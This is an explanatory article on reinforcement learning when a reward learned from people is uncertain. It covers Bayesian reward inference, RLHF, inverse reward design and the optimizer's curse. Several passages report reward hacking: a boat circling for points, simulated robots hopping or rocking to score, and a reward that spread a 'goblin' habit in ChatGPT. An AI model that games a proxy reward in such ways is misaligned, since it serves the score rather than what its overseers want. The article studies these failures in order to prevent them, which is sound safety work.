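# Robust reinforcement learning when the reward learned from people is uncertain

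## What it means for a reward function to be uncertain

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a reward function gives a numerical score to each action in each situation, and training pushes the system towards behaviour with a high total score. For chess, a designer can write this function in one line because the rules define a win. No such rule defines success at cleaning a table or answering a medical question, so designers must either write a function that roughly captures the task or let an algorithm infer one from what people do and say.

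Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, called the idea that a system can simply observe its reward a "convenient fiction" of the research literature. People find it very hard to turn their preferences into precise numbers, and they would have to do so for every situation and action. They also tend to confuse how good a situation is in itself with how good it is as a step towards something else.

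Reward uncertainty, or reward ambiguity, means that the evidence from people fits more than one reward function. Each function that fits is a reward hypothesis. One of them may be the true reward, which would express what the people concerned want, but the evidence does not single it out. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) asked how an agent should act when its objective is in doubt.

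### Policies, visits and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability of reaching each next state from the current state and action, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the total discounted reward it collects on average.

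One can add up that total step by step through time, but for the present subject it is more useful to add it up place by place. Let u(s, a) be the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting as γᵗ of a visit. These are the policy's visit frequencies. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, write the return as

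return(π, r) = Σ u(s, a) · r(s, a),

where the sum runs over all pairs of states and actions.

Suppose a robot crosses grass at its first step, dirt at its second, and reaches its target at the third, where the run ends. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the visit frequencies are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The return is the sum of each reward multiplied by its visit frequency, so if grass has a reward of −1, dirt 0 and the target 10, the return is −1 + 0 + 8.1 = 7.1. If the reward for grass is actually −3, the return is 5.1. We can calculate this without running the robot again because the visit frequencies depend on the policy and the environment, but not on the reward.

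For a fixed policy, the return is linear in the reward. Doubling every reward doubles the return, and a reward function halfway between two others gives a return halfway between theirs. Evaluating one policy under a thousand reward hypotheses therefore takes one set of visit frequencies and a thousand weighted sums. The best achievable return is not linear in the reward, because the policy that achieves it can change as the reward changes.

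Dividing u(s, a) by the total for all actions in state s gives the probability that the policy takes action a in that state, so a search over visit frequencies is also a search over policies. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as distance travelled and metres of grass crossed, the return is the sum of the policy's discounted feature totals, each multiplied by its weight. The uncertainty is then about a few weights instead of thousands of separate rewards.

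### Where a learned reward comes from

The evidence about the true reward usually takes the form of demonstrations, comparisons or a hand-written function.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a person demonstrates a task and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would make the demonstration optimal, or nearly so. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the problem as ill-posed, since infinitely many reward functions may make the expert's policy optimal. Some are trivial, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. The plausible ones matter more. For example, a driver who goes the long way round a field may want to spare the field or may just like the road. Either reward would keep a robot on the road, but the two would lead to different behavior at a field with no road around it.

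Demonstrations also have a practical limit. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out that people cannot easily demonstrate the movements of a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own, though they can often recognise good behaviour when they see it. This is a reason to use comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two examples of behaviour.

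Brown (2025), in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, notes that even domain experts often get a reward function wrong when they write it by hand. A proxy reward is one that the system optimises in place of the true reward, whether a person wrote it or an algorithm learned it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed treating a written proxy as further evidence of what its designer wanted, and interpreting it in light of the environments the designer wrote it for.

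All this evidence can feed the same calculation. Bayes' rule gives

P(R | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | R) · P(R).

Here P(R) is the probability of a reward hypothesis R before seeing the evidence, and P(evidence | R) is the probability that people would have produced that evidence if R were the true reward. The result is the posterior, which gives a probability for each hypothesis. Calculating P(evidence | R) requires a model of human behaviour, and the usual models allow for mistakes. For instance, *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) assumes that the demonstrator takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones, and uses one parameter to set how far to trust the demonstrator's skill.

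### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula

Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and asked which clip they preferred. People took three to five seconds on average to answer, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers trained a neural network, called a reward model, to learn a reward that predicted these answers.

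The link between rewards and answers is the Bradley–Terry formula. If option A has score r(A) and option B has score r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

A video clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards over the clip. If two clips have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 50 percent. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring clip to 73 percent, two points to 88 percent and four points to 98 percent. Elo ratings in chess similarly convert a difference in points into a chance of winning.

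Training adjusts the scores to make the observed answers as probable as possible. For each answer, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the option the person chose. If the model assigned that option 88 percent, the loss is about 0.13. If it assigned 12 percent, the loss is about 2.1, and the training step moves the scores much further.

Only differences between scores enter the Bradley–Terry formula. Adding five points to every option's score changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot determine the overall level of a reward, and Christiano and colleagues had to normalise their predictors for this reason. The size of a difference reflects how consistently people choose one option over the other. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) present the formula as one of a family of noise models, in which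 each option has a latent reward and random noise affects the comparison. A different assumption about the noise gives a different curve relating score differences to choice probabilities. Bradley–Terry is therefore a modelling choice, and if people's errors follow some other pattern, the learned scores will be distorted.

### Training a language model against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same idea to language models. Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score responses. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning.

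The reward model has seen only a minute part of everything a language model could write, and its scores become unreliable far from the responses that people judged. Developers therefore charge the policy for departing from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before reward optimisation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) added such a charge to keep the policy from moving too far from the original model. In the form that Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give as standard, training maximises

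E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π produces, and π_ref is the reference policy. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the responses that π produces, of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on responses that were rare before. The number β sets the price. (Halpern and colleagues write the same penalty with 1/β, so a large β means a weak penalty in their notation and a strong one here.)

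For a fixed reward the best policy has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, and one scores a single point higher. With β = 1, the best policy produces the higher-scoring response 73 percent of the time. With β = 0.2, the exponent is five times as large and the share rises to over 99 percent. When the penalty is this weak, a one-point error in the reward model is enough to make the policy produce one response almost every time, a danger that Halpern and colleagues also stress.

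In Markov decision process terms, the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode ends after that response. The visit frequency of a prompt and response is the probability of the prompt times the probability that the policy gives that response to it. The expected score is still linear in the reward. The penalty is not linear in the policy, but it does not include the reward.

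### Three kinds of doubt

A system can fail to deliver what people want because its designers have the wrong reward, because the people who judged it made errors, or because of bad luck. These causes need separate names, but the literature's terms are not much help. Writers usually distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. However, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies "aleatoric" to variation in human annotations, while Brown, Niekum and Petrik apply it to random transitions in the environment.

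Reward uncertainty means not knowing which hypothesis about the reward is true, while label noise is error and inconsistency in people's answers. Both can lead to the same prediction. Suppose a reward model predicts a 50 percent chance that people prefer response A to response B. The responses may be about equally good, or the posterior may be split evenly between a hypothesis in which A leads by four points and one in which B does. Under Bradley–Terry, those two hypotheses give A a 98 percent and a 2 percent chance of being preferred, which average to 50. If the responses are equally good, the next person's answer is random and provides almost no information. If the posterior is split, a single answer moves it from 50–50 to 98–2. An ordinary reward model outputs one score per response, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. *RewardUQ* (2026) criticizes the standard method for this limitation.

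Label noise also affects how fast reward uncertainty shrinks. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one option is far better. Under that assumption, the same single answer moves the posterior only to about 93–7. Asking about the same pair repeatedly averages out the noise but gives no information about kinds of responses or terrain that never came up. Some apparent noise is not error, because annotators may want different things. Halpern and colleagues observe that common methods nevertheless treat their conflicting answers as noisy readings of one shared truth.

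Chance in the environment, such as a wheel slipping or a pedestrian stepping out, is separate from both reward uncertainty and label noise. It remains even when the reward is known exactly, and the expected return already averages over it. Javed and colleagues note that most work on robust reinforcement learning has dealt with uncertain dynamics and treated the reward as known. Language models involve almost no chance of this kind, because each new piece of text is simply appended to what came before, so Hahami and colleagues locate the randomness that matters in the reward. Robust reinforcement learning with a learned reward mainly addresses reward uncertainty and label noise.

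### Three routes

For example, a robot has to reach a target and can take a shortcut, a long detour, or a mixed route that uses part of the shortcut. The shortcut crosses a kind of ground that the people who trained the robot never showed it or mentioned, and their evidence is consistent with three reward hypotheses. Crossing this ground is harmless under hypothesis A, slightly harmful under B, and seriously damaging under C.

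| Route | Return under A (probability 0.6) | Return under B (probability 0.3) | Return under C (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 6 | −20 |
| Mixed route | 7 | 4 | −6 |
| Detour | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each entry is an average return, so it already accounts for slipping wheels and other accidents. The −20 is what the shortcut returns on average if C is the true reward, not the result of an unlucky trip. More driving practice would not reduce the uncertainty about which column applies, because only people can supply evidence about that.

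The shortcut is the best route under A and B, which together have a probability of 0.9. Compared with the detour, it gains 9 points under A and 5 under B but loses 21 under C. A robot could not match the mixed route by tossing a fair coin to choose between the shortcut and the detour. Its average returns would be 5.5 under A, 3.5 under B and −9.5 under C, all lower than those of the mixed route.

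The weight the last column deserves may depend on the robot's purpose. Brown, Niekum and Petrik contrast a driverless car, which should treat an unfamiliar object on the road as a hazard, with a vacuuming robot, for which an unfamiliar pattern on the floor poses much less risk. A designer might go by the average return, the worst case, the regret or the average over the worst few hypotheses. These criteria may favor different routes, so the designer still has to decide which route the robot should take, even when all the probabilities and returns are known.

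## Writing a reward down, and treating it as evidence

The robot with the shortcut faces three reward hypotheses because nobody told it what the unfamiliar ground is worth. Even for simple tasks, a designer would find it hard to prevent this uncertainty by scoring everything exactly in advance, because of three difficulties that Regan and Boutilier describe.

### Why exact rewards are hard to write

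Ranking outcomes is easier than putting numbers on them. Most owners of a cleaning robot would rather it spilled a glass of water than scratched the table. If the designer sets the penalty at 1 for a spill and 5 for a scratch, the robot will accept up to four spills to avoid one scratch. If she raises the scratch penalty to 50, it will accept up to 49. Few owners could say which penalty they want, though the two robots would clean quite differently.

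The designer also has to score every action in every situation. In one of Regan and Boutilier's test problems, a controller divides three units of computing capacity between two servers, each with three levels of demand. Even this toy problem has 90 states and 10 actions, and so needs 900 rewards. Scoring a few features instead shortens the list, but then someone has to choose the features. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) sets out a procedure for turning goals into measurable quantities. For driving, it translates "minimise collisions" into peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). A car that brakes hard to avoid a cyclist would also score badly on these measures.

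Finally, people confuse immediate reward with long-term value. A full fuel tank is valuable only because of the journeys it makes possible. If a designer gives a delivery van 5 points for every refill, the best policy may be to burn fuel and refill all day. DeepMind (2020) warns that intermediate rewards like this, which designers add to make learning easier, can change the optimal policy unless they are "potential-based". For a potential-based reward, the designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), such as the amount of fuel in the tank, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′. The van then loses points as the tank empties and regains them when it refills. If the potential is zero wherever a run ends, the added rewards cancel over the run except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so they don't change how policies rank.

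In practice, designers adjust their rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications on self-driving, and researchers from eight of them described how they designed their rewards. All eight had written a linear reward, then changed its weights or features by hand until the learned policy satisfied them. A reward designed this way has been tested only in the situations the designer looked at.

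### Rewards satisfied in unwanted ways

In the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress round it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a system that learned to play for these points. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them repeatedly, while catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track. On average it scored 20 percent higher than human players. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. For people it roughly does, because someone trying to win hits targets on the way.

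The problem remains when a language model writes the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes a reward as code, a policy trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the result. The researchers judged the policies partly by the rewards that come with standard robot simulations, and these were faulty as well. On the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a set of tests for simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward. Two of the researchers watched the videos and rated all nine as unnatural. To check that the learning algorithm wasn't the cause, the team scripted two policies by hand, which earned a similar reward by hopping backwards or rocking in place. Two raters make a very small study, but a large panel isn't needed to establish that hopping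 backwards is not walking. In another simulation, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its uses of "goblin". The habit also spread to responses outside that personality, where the reward had never applied.

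### Inverse reward design

When a designer tunes a reward until the robot behaves well, the reward is good evidence of what she wants in the situations she tested, but very little evidence of what she wants in others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this observation into a probability model called inverse reward design. In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. It does not occur to her that the robot might meet lava. The model assumes that Alice is more likely to write a proxy reward the higher the return, under the true reward, of the behaviour it produces in the training environment.

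Let π_p be the policy that the robot would follow in the training environment if it optimised the proxy p. For a reward hypothesis R, the probability that Alice writes p is

P(p | R) = exp(κ · return(π_p, R)) / Z(R), with Z(R) = Σ exp(κ · return(π_q, R)),

where the sum runs over every proxy q that she could have written. The number κ is the skill we credit her with. At κ = 0 she writes proxies at random, and as κ grows she almost always writes one of the best. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it β, but it has nothing to do with the β of the KL penalty.) Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, with the proxy p as the evidence.

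Suppose the training map offers two routes to the target. One crosses a patch of grass, while the other keeps to dirt and costs 1 point in extra steps. Crossing grass is truly worth either −3 or 0, and crossing lava either −10 or 0, so there are four reward hypotheses, and we start with all four equally probable. Alice may write any of the four as her proxy. She writes "grass −3, lava 0", and the robot duly takes the dirt route. With κ = 1, the calculation gives:

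| Reward hypothesis | Return of grass route | Return of dirt route | Probability that Alice writes her proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass −3, lava 0 | −3 | −1 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Grass −3, lava −10 | −3 | −1 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Grass 0, lava 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Grass 0, lava −10 | 0 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

In the first row, each proxy that leads to the dirt route contributes exp(−1) = 0.37 to Z, and each that leads to the grass route contributes exp(−3) = 0.05. Two of the four possible proxies lead to each route, so Z is 2 × (0.37 + 0.05) = 0.84, and Alice's proxy has a probability of 0.37 / 0.84 = 0.44.

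Her proxy raises the probability that grass is bad from 50 to 77 percent. It leaves the probability that lava is bad at 50 percent, even though she wrote a zero for lava, because that zero did not affect what the robot did in training. Crediting her with more skill raises the probability that grass is bad further, to 95 percent at κ = 3, but still leaves lava at 50.

The four rows in this example differ only because of the normalising constant Z(R). The numerator is the same in every row, since the dirt route loses 1 point under every hypothesis. Z(R) measures how well Alice could have done by writing a different proxy. If grass were harmless, she could have written one that sent the robot straight across it, and the fact that she did not is evidence that grass is bad.

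Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that two rewards which would produce similar behaviour in training should count as equally likely. In the formula, this holds exactly when their returns are the same on every training route or differ by the same constant on every route. Rewards that agree only on the best route get similar probabilities. If grass were worth −10 instead of −3, the robot would still take the dirt route, but the probability of Alice's proxy would be 0.50 instead of 0.44, because sending the robot across the grass would have been a worse mistake.

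All of this depends on knowing where Alice tested her robot. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper on imperfect proxies, assumes instead that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward. This assumption is convenient for proofs, but it means that knowing the environment cannot help anyone interpret what the designer wrote.

### The normalising constant

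With four possible proxies, we can calculate Z(R) by hand. When the weights can take any value, the sum becomes an integral over infinitely many proxies, and each one requires solving a planning problem to find out what the robot would do with it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations.

One approach is to draw a limited number of proxies at random, plan with each, and add up the results. They found that including the hypothesis under test among the proxies helped.

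The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all routes through the training environment:

Z(R) ≈ (Σ exp(return of the route under R))^κ.

This approximation turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would behave in training under the proxy, then infers the reward as if a person had demonstrated that behaviour κ times. The more skilled we assume the designer is, the larger κ is. For Alice's two routes, the approximation and the exact sum give the same posterior at κ = 1. At κ = 3, the approximation gives a 97 percent probability that grass is bad, and the exact sum gives 95 percent.

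### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on Lavaland, a simulated grid in which a robot moves towards a target. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. One robot treated the proxy as the true reward, and the others each used a posterior from one of the two approximations. The researchers measured the share of test runs in which each robot touched lava.

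The posterior alone doesn't determine a route, so the researchers also had to choose a planning method. They drew a set of rewards from the posterior and scored each square by its lowest value under any of them. This worked better than choosing a single worst reward for the whole route, probably because a single reward would have to assign low values to every kind of terrain at once. Worst-case plans also depend on what counts as a reward of zero, for which the researchers used the average features of the training map.

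The experiment had four conditions. In two of them, the robot received clean signals about the terrain:

- **Side effects.** The robot had an indicator for each terrain type, including lava, but training gave no evidence about the weight on lava.
- **Reward hacking.** Two sensors each identified the terrain, and in training they always agreed. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.

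The other two conditions were more realistic, because the robot had no lava indicator. It saw 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the hidden terrain type. Alice's intended rewards were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

- **Raw observations.** The researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of the three familiar terrains.
- **Classifier features.** A classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on its output.

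With clean signals, the robots that used inverse reward design avoided the lava that the literal robot drove into, and they were less easily misled by squares that looked like the target to only one sensor. The results with raw observations were much the same, which is more impressive because neither the designer nor the robot had any concept of lava. Some rewards that fitted the training data happened to penalise the numbers that lava produces, and the worst-case planner took those rewards into account. Every method did worse with the classifier, which had no label for lava and so was fairly likely to label at least one lava square a target. The inference used only the classifier's output.

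The experiment was lenient in some respects. No human designer took part. The measure counted only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. The researchers also chose their planning method by trying several on the feature sets of the two simpler conditions, then reused those feature sets in the main experiment.

They acknowledge three limits of the method. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, or close to one. If the robot saw each terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what Alice wants, and the posterior would be spread over wrong reward functions. The inference also has to solve planning problems repeatedly, which is feasible on a small grid but not in the environments where most robots work. Finally, the error model treats the designer's mistakes as random, so if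 she consistently underrates some danger, the robot interprets this as her preference.

Because the robot is cautious about anything new, it will avoid lava, but it will also avoid a giant pot of gold if no training map contained one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would have to ask the designer follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) pursued this idea.

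### One reward for each environment

Inverse reward design takes the designer's proxy as it comes. The same model can also make the proxy easier to write. Designers usually tune one reward for several training environments at once, and a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one often spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. These rewards may contradict one another, since each has to work only in its own environment. The robot treats each as evidence and multiplies the likelihoods:

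P(R | p₁, …, p_N) ∝ P(p₁ | R) · … · P(p_N | R) · P(R).

Suppose Alice had a second training map on which the direct route crosses lava and a detour again loses 1 point. For this map she writes "grass 0, lava −10". Her two proxies disagree about both terrains, but each zero is for a terrain that was missing from its map. At κ = 1, the probability that grass and lava are both bad rises from 38 to 60 percent.

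Ratner and colleagues tested this on people they recruited online. Thirty participants set rewards for a grid world by moving sliders, and sixty did so for a simulated robot arm that had to move near a person, a vase and a table. Each participant set both one joint reward and separate rewards. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less a policy earns under the true reward than the best policy would. On average over the two studies, setting separate rewards took 51.4 percent less time and led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments. Participants also rated separate rewards 84.6 percent higher for ease of use.

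Some of that improvement might have come from the Bayesian inference rather than the separate rewards, so the researchers applied the same inference to the joint rewards. This lowered the regret of the joint rewards in the grid world, but separate rewards still did significantly better in both studies.

In further grid-world studies with a wider range of maps, the average savings from separate rewards shrank to 25.7 percent of the time and 43.6 percent of the regret. Separate rewards helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With all five on every map, the designer has to weigh them all against each other each time, and the two approaches performed about the same. They also performed about the same with only two types per map, when the trade-offs are trivial. The time saving was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. Maps on which only a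 few rewards produced the right route were harder to write rewards for, but they led to lower regret, because getting such a map right rules out more hypotheses.

In all these studies, participants saw the route the robot was supposed to take and only had to find a reward that produced it. Real designers also have to choose the route. Ratner and colleagues had the robot maximise its average return under the posterior, which amounts to planning with a single averaged reward. The lower regret therefore came entirely from a better estimate of the true reward, not from caution about what the designers had left unspecified.

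## What is lost by ignoring the uncertainty

Ratner and colleagues conceded that planning with a single averaged reward "disregards reward uncertainty", but this loses nothing in many cases. Any argument for a more cautious method has to start from this fact.

### When averaging costs nothing

Let R̄ be the average reward function, which gives each state and action its mean reward under the posterior. For any policy π with visit frequencies u(s, a),

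E[return(π, R)] = E[Σ u(s, a) · R(s, a)]

= Σ u(s, a) · E[R(s, a)] = return(π, R̄).

The second line holds because the visit frequencies do not depend on the reward. The equality is true of every policy, so the policy with the highest average return over the posterior is the best policy for R̄. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proved this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and concluded that one can solve a single ordinary planning problem instead of searching for a policy that does well across the whole posterior.

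For example, the robot that earned 7.1 when grass was worth −1 and 5.1 when grass was worth −3 averages 6.1 if the two values are equally probable. Its return is also 6.1 when grass is worth −2.

The mean reward R̄ may be a reward that the evidence rules out. If a courier robot thinks a parcel belongs either at the front door or at the back, with equal probability, R̄ gives half credit for each door, though no customer values the two doors equally. But if the robot has to choose now, with no further information, it can't expect more than half credit anyway.

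Optimising the average reward R̄ also minimises average regret, since the best achievable return under each hypothesis does not depend on what the robot does. Ramachandran and Amir state their theorem for a family of measures that includes the square root of the summed squares of the losses in different states, but their proof only works for the plain sum. If a measure weights large losses more than proportionally, the best policy for R̄ may not minimise the average loss.

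The result also holds for language models trained with a KL penalty. The penalty does not depend on the reward, so if several reward models are equally probable, training on their average gives the highest average score after the penalty.

A system therefore loses nothing by averaging if it has the right posterior, only the average return matters, and no more evidence about the reward will arrive. Real systems meet none of these conditions, and many don't compute an average at all.

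### A best guess is not an average

Suppose the robot with three routes has slightly more worrying evidence, so that hypotheses A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Hypothesis A is still the likeliest, and under A the shortcut is best. The average returns are:

- **Shortcut:** 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 − 0.2 × 20 = 2.8
- **Mixed route:** 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 3.5
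- **Detour:** 1

A robot that plans with the likeliest hypothesis takes the shortcut and gives up 0.7 points per trip compared with one that averages over the hypotheses. Both robots are built to maximize average return, so the loss comes from the first robot calculating that average wrongly, not from a difference in caution.

Which hypothesis is most likely also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we split A into two almost identical versions with a probability of 0.25 each, B becomes the most likely hypothesis. The robot's forecast for the shortcut then drops from 10 to 6 with no new evidence, although the average across the hypotheses does not change.

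Choi and Kim (2011) showed that most earlier algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning fit a framework that picks the likeliest reward. Ramachandran and Amir argue that the posterior in these problems typically has several separate peaks, so the mean represents it better than the highest peak. In their example, an expert's behaviour in a world of four states has at least three reasonable explanations, each with the high reward in a different state. They tested averaging over rewards on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated experts that were good but not perfect. The resulting policies lost much less under the true reward than those of an older algorithm that returns one reward. Standard reward models for language have the same weakness, because training produces one set of network weights that fits the comparisons well.

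### Rare disasters and unasked questions

Under the original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the shortcut has an average return of 5.8, the mixed route 4.8 and the detour 1. Averaging now favours the shortcut, despite a 10 percent chance that it does serious damage.

If C is true, the robot loses an average of 20 points a trip until someone notices, so the damage accumulates instead of evening out over time. A manufacturer that sells a thousand such robots runs a 10 percent risk that all of them are causing damage. The average return is the same whether the losses are scattered or come all at once, so people who care about the difference need another criterion.

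The choice is also sensitive to the numbers we know least about. If we keep A twice as probable as B and raise the probability of C, the mixed route becomes better than the shortcut when C reaches 16 percent. The robot therefore has to know whether the chance of serious damage is nearer 10 percent or 20 percent, but the people who trained it never mentioned this kind of ground.

Averaging also requires the returns under C to be in the same units as those under A and B. Suppose we double every return in the C column. The new hypothesis ranks all policies as the old one did, so a perfect demonstrator would behave the same way under either. But the shortcut's average falls to 3.8 and the mixed route's to 4.2, so the robot changes its route. Some kinds of evidence do not supply a common scale for the hypotheses.

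The remaining condition was that no more evidence would arrive. R̄ is all a robot needs for acting now, but it doesn't show how much the hypotheses differed. The mean reward for grass is −2 whether every hypothesis puts it near −2 or half put it at −20 and half at +16. A robot that keeps only the mean has no reason to ask anyone about grass, even when the benefit of one answer would far outweigh the trouble of asking.

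### Choosing the highest score

If ten responses are equally good and a reward model scores them with independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be too high by 1.54 on average. With 100 responses it will be too high by 2.51, and with 1,000 by 3.24. Each score is unbiased on its own, but picking the highest score introduces a bias because a response with a large positive error is more likely to be picked.

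*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several investments and an executive picks the one with the highest estimate. The executive should expect disappointment, meaning that the chosen investment will on average be worth less than its estimate. The size of the shortfall depends on how much the options' true values differ. The figures below, from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper, are for three options and are in units of the standard deviation of the estimation errors.

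| Gap between one true value and the next | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper reported too low a disappointment at a gap of 1, only 0.22, so its first readers would have thought the effect fades much faster than it does.

The executive can be disappointed even when she decides well. In the top row she is most disappointed, but she could not have chosen better because the options are equally good. If all the estimates are equally reliable and she has no other information, she should still pick the option with the highest estimate, but expect it to turn out worse than its estimate.

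Ignoring uncertainty can lead to worse decisions when some estimates are less reliable than others. In a discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay about Smith and Winkler's paper, one reader proposed a choice between ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is labeled 50, which is nearly exact. The labels on the other nine can be off by as much as 19 in either direction, and the highest is 60. Each of those nine boxes held 45 coins, so anyone who chose the box with the highest label would have ended up with about five fewer coins than the first box held.

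Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior and rank the options by their posterior means. Let μᵢ be the true value of option i, V the full set of estimates, and mᵢ = E[μᵢ | V] the posterior mean. Whichever option i* the executive picks, she picks it on the basis of V, so

E[μᵢ* | V] = mᵢ*.

On average, the chosen option's true value equals its posterior mean, however many options there were. This is not true of the raw estimates. They are right on average for a given set of true values, but the executive knows only the estimates.

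If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, and the errors average zero, the posterior mean is

m = prior mean + (score − prior mean) × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error)).

Suppose the true quality of responses and the errors in their scores both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The highest score among 100 responses will then be about 3.5. The formula halves it to about 1.8, which matches the average true quality of the top-scoring response. When the error variances differ, applying the formula can also change the ranking. A response with a score of 3 and an error variance of 3 has a posterior mean of 0.75, while one with a score of 2 and an error variance of 0.25 has a posterior mean of 1.6.

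In a proof about language models, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a version of the mean-reward equivalence that makes the data explicit. If the proxy reward for each response is its posterior mean given all the comparisons, then any policy that relies on those comparisons has an expected true reward equal to its expected proxy reward. Optimising such a proxy harder could not lower the true reward on average.

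Ordinary reward models lack this assurance. Their training does not pull the score of an unfamiliar response towards a sensible prior by the right amount, and for most responses nobody has worked out what that amount is. Another reader of the essay made the same complaint about the remedy in general, that the corrected estimates are only as good as the prior and the assumed error sizes.

### Ten reward models and three responses

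The errors in learned rewards vary a great deal from one response to the next. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024, revised October 2026), Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan trained ten reward models on the same roughly 50,000 comparisons with the same settings. All ten then scored the same responses from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, on a scale from 1 to 20. The table gives the median variance across the ten models.

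| Test set | Variance of the score for the preferred response | Variance of its lead over the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

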